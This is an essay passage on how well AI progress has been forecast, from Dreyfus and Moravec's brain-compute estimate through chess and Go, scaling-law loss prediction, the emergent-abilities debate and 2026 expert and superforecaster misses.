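The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought such optimism absurd. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he compared the early successes to climbing a tree and reporting progress towards the moon. He argued that people understand a situation as a whole, and that programmers could not write that understanding down as rules. He was largely right about rule-based AI, which never handled everyday language well. Chess was a weaker example, because he stressed how badly programs played and then lost to one, Mac Hack, in 1967.

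His argument did not exclude networks that learn without explicit rules. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus doubted that such a network would generalise as people do unless it had human needs, a human body and human culture. Language models handle everyday language well without a body. A defender of the Dreyfuses could reply that the models learn human culture from their training text.

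### Moravec's estimate of the brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the early forecast most relevant to whether old methods just needed faster machines. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), he argued that computers were millions of times too weak for AI, and that researchers were wasting their ingenuity trying to make up the difference. He compared computing power to the power of an aircraft engine, saying that no design can fly if the engine is too weak, but almost any design can if the engine has much more power than the minimum.

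Hans Moravec's best-known calculation is in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998). It starts from the retina, one of the few pieces of nervous tissue whose job programmers had tried to copy.

- The retina sends the brain about a million signals, each of which reports an edge or a movement about ten times a second.
- A computer-vision program needed about 100 instructions for each such report. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second.
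- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

Moravec extended the trend in computer prices and expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s. Ten years earlier, in *Mind Children*, he had put the requirement at 10¹³ operations a second and expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach it by 2010 and a $1,000 computer by 2030. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card released in 2022 at $1,599, does about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP a second. Moravec forecast the price of computation decades ahead remarkably well.

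Moravec also attributed AI's slow progress from 1960 to 1990 to a lack of computing power. The typical AI program ran at about a million instructions a second throughout that period, he wrote, because as prices fell, researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. Sevilla and colleagues found that the compute used for notable systems doubled about every 20 months before 2010, which would multiply it by roughly 260,000 over those thirty years. Both could be right, since a list of notable systems selects for researchers with unusual resources.

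It's harder to say that Moravec predicted AI. He scaled up an estimate for the retina to the whole brain, which assumes that all nervous tissue does about the same amount of useful calculation per gram. Joseph Carlsmith's report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) considered several methods and gave a plausible range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP a second. If the price of computation falls tenfold every five years, a computer at the top of that range reaches a given price 20 years after one at the bottom.

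John McCarthy disagreed that hardware was the obstacle. He thought the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough, if only people knew how to program them. Moravec's number can't settle this because it is only an estimate of the computing power needed.

The calculation also leaves out training. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take a machine that does 10¹⁴ FLOP a second about 6,000 years. Language models arrived in the early 2020s because companies bought chips by the tens of thousands. Cheap machines reached Moravec's threshold in the same years, but this seems to me to be a coincidence, or at best the two were results of the same fall in prices.

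Moravec was also wrong about the order in which abilities would arrive. He expected robots to match lizards, then mice, then monkeys, and to reach human level around 2040. Computers learned to write essays and solve mathematical problems while household robots were still clumsy. He had reason to expect this, because he had observed in 1988 that it was easier to make computers play checkers and do intelligence tests than to give them the physical skills of a one-year-old.

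### Chess and Go

Chess was easier to forecast because the winning method stayed much the same. The Deep Blue team expected about 200 Elo points from each tenfold increase in speed. The chess machine Belle had a master's rating of about 2250 in the early 1980s, and Deep Blue was almost 800 times faster, or about 2.9 tenfold increases. That adds 580 points, for a rating of 2830, close to Kasparov's rating of about 2800 in 1997. If computers had doubled in speed every 20 months from 1981, an 800-fold increase would have taken 16 years, until 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov. The exact match is luck, because Deep Blue used hundreds of special chips and a much better scoring formula. Still, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 1990, from the trend in chess programs, that a computer would beat the best human players by 2000.

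The same reasoning could support a sceptic. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet McCarthy and others that no program would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won the bet in 1978. He lost to Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, in 1989.

Extrapolation failed for Go. In 1997, shortly after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist and Go player Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat people at Go. It took 19 years. His pessimism was sensible given the methods he knew about. A Go position offers about 250 moves, so even with ideal alpha-beta search, each extra ply multiplies the work by √250, or about 16, compared with 6 in chess. A computer a thousand times faster would search only two and a half plies deeper, and nobody had a good formula for scoring the positions it reached.

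AlphaGo used a learned score, which Hut had no reason to expect. Specialists who made forecasts much closer to the event were wrong too. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs of the time, guessed in 2014 that a program would beat the best players in maybe ten years, but it took less than two.

### Predicting a model's error

With large language models, forecasters could calculate some results in advance. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted the model's final error on program code before training finished. OpenAI trained small models with the same method, using at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. It then fitted a scaling law that levels off at a minimum error, and extended the curve to GPT-4's compute. The finished model's error matched the prediction almost exactly.

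OpenAI also tried to predict how well GPT-4 would solve programming problems, measured by its pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. It assumed that the average of −log(pass rate) falls as a power of compute. Suppose all problems are equally hard, the average starts at 3.0 and the exponent is 0.15. The pass rate is then e⁻³, or 5%. With a thousand times as much compute, the average falls to 1.06 and the pass rate rises to 35%. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

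This was the most precise of the successful forecasts in the record, and also the narrowest. OpenAI had already chosen the method, the data, the amount of compute and roughly the date, so it only had to predict the error. Fitting a curve in this way could not have predicted in 2012 that Transformers would be invented.

### Whether abilities appear abruptly

A model's error matters mainly as a guide to what the model can do, and in 2022 it looked like a poor guide. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Jason Wei and colleagues, collected tasks, including arithmetic, on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. If abilities appear like that, a smooth error curve doesn't help predict them.

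In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of the jumps in ability came from how researchers scored answers, such as giving credit for a ten-symbol answer only if all ten symbols were right.

| Chance of getting one symbol right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
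| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The left column rises steadily, while the right column seems to jump suddenly from zero. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, the improvement became smooth. On one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the abilities reported to appear abruptly did so under one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

I think they were right about the measurements, but this helped forecasters less than it seemed to. A person who needs a correct sum has no use for nine correct digits out of ten, so the abrupt curve is often the relevant one. To predict it, forecasters have to pick the task in advance and measure small models on it with a finer score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024), also found tasks on which models did no better than chance until their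 error fell below a certain level, even with a smooth score.

### The 2026 break in pretraining loss

OpenAI's figures from November 2026 show a break in the trend in models' error and let us compare that error with their abilities. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Raschka explains that the measure uses natural logarithms, so these scores correspond to choosing among about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1 equally likely options.

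Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. At the rate Cotra and Denain measured after February 2026, moving from a model at 0.76 to one at 0.70 would take less than five months, compared with nearly three years at the earlier rate. A forecaster with the right method, measure and threshold would still have been wrong about the date by years if they had used the earlier rate.

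An ordinary scaling law doesn't predict such a break. If compute grows by the same percentage every year, the reducible error also shrinks by a constant percentage, so each year's drop is smaller than the last. OpenAI must have changed something else, or increased compute much faster than before. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute, which OpenAI hasn't published.

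The most mundane explanation for the apparent acceleration is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had by most accounts failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. The figures fit this fairly well. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, though they were almost three years apart. A line drawn through a stall and then a recovery will show a sharp acceleration even if the underlying methods improved steadily.

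Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published in December, offers a rough check, though the two companies tested their models on different data, so the curves are not directly comparable. METR, the research organisation where Cotra and Denain work, thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly, and that it had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was nearly flat, as one would expect if part of OpenAI's break was a recovery. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the source of this comparison, also reports that OpenAI's acceleration is four to ten times, depending on how one fits the lines.

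Mowshowitz also relays the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be a measurement artefact. OpenAI acknowledges that it held back only a small amount of data. It has also changed how its models split text into tokens, and longer tokens are harder to predict, which would distort the scores unless OpenAI corrected for it. Mowshowitz doubts that this accounts for the break, and so do I, given the break's size.

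Gains in ability did not coincide with drops in OpenAI's loss. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of many tests began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, when the loss was barely moving. The loss began to fall sharply in 2026, but Techkoll reports no matching change in trend in either Epoch AI's index or METR's.

Reinforcement learning explains much of the earlier gap, because it improves a model after developers have measured its loss. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but ability scores of 127 and 149. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same loss, ability rose about half as fast over time as among the best open models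 generally (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

The absence of a matching jump in 2026 still needs explaining. METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use a long written answer to work towards a solution, and that this can raise test scores while the loss hardly changes. Presumably it can also hold scores back while the loss falls. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a related exception for the earlier period. Progress sped up on three of its four ability measures, but not on the fourth, a set of programming tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

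Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. As far as I know this is true. OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's loss very accurately, but no one had predicted how low a model's loss would have to be for it to prove open conjectures, for example.

### Panels of experts and superforecasters

Formulas don't show which abilities a model will have at a given level of error, so forecasters have also asked people for predictions. Organisers have often compared the predictions of AI specialists with those of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments on world events.

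Forecasters and AI specialists have both mostly underestimated AI progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley commissioned professional forecasts for MATH, a collection of competition problems. The best model then scored about 7%, and the forecasters expected 13% by June 2022. Google's Minerva reached 50% by that date. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants gave probabilities for four AI results that later happened by their deadlines, including a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. On average, the superforecasters had given these results a 9.7% chance and the specialists 24.6%.

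Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked a newer set of forecasts, including his own.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming contest, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task a model completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
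| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were already higher than most people's. He traces his error to early 2025, when he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last. He forecast progress about halfway between the old and new trends, but progress continued at the faster rate. He finds that leaders of AI companies did better than the panels if one reads their "six months" as six to eighteen months.

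Most of these misses stem from the same acceleration, so a forecaster who failed to predict it would get nearly all of them wrong. Forecasters also did well on some questions. Most correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

The wording of a question can change a forecast as much as new evidence does. In the 2023 edition of a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, while the median date for machines being able to fully automate every occupation was 2116. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should have been close. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one in the previous year's survey.

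The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has revised its dates three times this year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecast relied on METR's measure of the longest tasks that models can complete, judged by how long the tasks take people. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR's estimate of the doubling time for this measure fell from seven months to about three and a half. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working year of 2,000 hours requires eleven doublings, which would take more than six years at the old rate and just over three at the new one.

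In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) barely changed the dates but admitted that the measure had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows how long a task AI would have to be able to complete before it could replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite length would be enough.

A larger change came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their main evidence is a METR estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. They convert this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of that acceleration happening by November below 4%.

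The group was right to revise its forecast after such a large miss. But METR would not have been surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3, and at the low end AI's contribution would be small. Several of the group's other calculations, which give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, extend trends from the same recent months. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, has held up better than most forecasts. Events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace it predicted.

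Extrapolating trends has worked for predicting AI's own forecasting ability. Alexander (2026) recalls in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that people who extrapolate trends had long expected AI to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that by July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute could no longer distinguish AI from skilled human forecasters on its own test. A year earlier, de Neufville, a forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting company, had argued that language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting.

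### Forecasters remembered because they were right

People quote Moravec today because cheap chips reached his number in the decade he named. Suppose 100 people each pick a year at random from a span of fifty. About six of them will come within a year of the true date by luck, and they will later seem to have foreseen it. If each person also picked one of five methods at random, about one of those six would have the right method too.

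To avoid this, one has to collect forecasts without regard to how they turned out. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala did so in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), which examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made, and experts' dates were similar to non-experts'. A prediction of "about twenty years from now" is not very informative when people have been making it for half a century, even if the most recent of them turn out to be right.

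Forecasts that name a method are rarer, and more useful for judging whether anyone understood what was coming. In July 1958 *The New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected Rosenblatt's perceptron to read and write in about a year, at a cost of $100,000. The Navy expected later perceptrons to recognise people, call out their names and translate speech instantly. Descendants of the perceptron now do all of that, so the Navy had picked the right family of methods but was wrong about the date by more than half a century. The forecast didn't mention the training of hidden layers, which made these abilities possible.

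In 1982, Japan's government launched the Fifth Generation project, committing itself to build intelligent computers within ten years by using logic programming on parallel machines. The engineers built the machines but did not make them intelligent, and other researchers mostly abandoned the approach. If logic programming had succeeded, historians would presumably credit the planners with foresight.

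Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that computers would pass Turing's test by 2029. That looks good now, although he had in mind a stricter test than a five-minute conversation. He expected engineers to get there by scanning the brain and copying its methods, but nobody did it that way. Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet, was right about the general method but gave no date. In a 2014 talk he told researchers that if they trained a very big neural network on a large dataset, "success is guaranteed". The network he was presenting was an LSTM, a design that transformers later largely replaced.

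Forecasters looking one or two years ahead have named the right method and come close on the date. *AI 2027* and Todd both did this in April 2025, and the four sources of progress Todd named have all kept working. By then, language models had been the leading approach for years, so both forecasts mainly had to judge how fast a known method would keep improving. I know of no one before 2012 who predicted that large neural networks trained on text would succeed in the 2020s and said roughly what they would be able to do.
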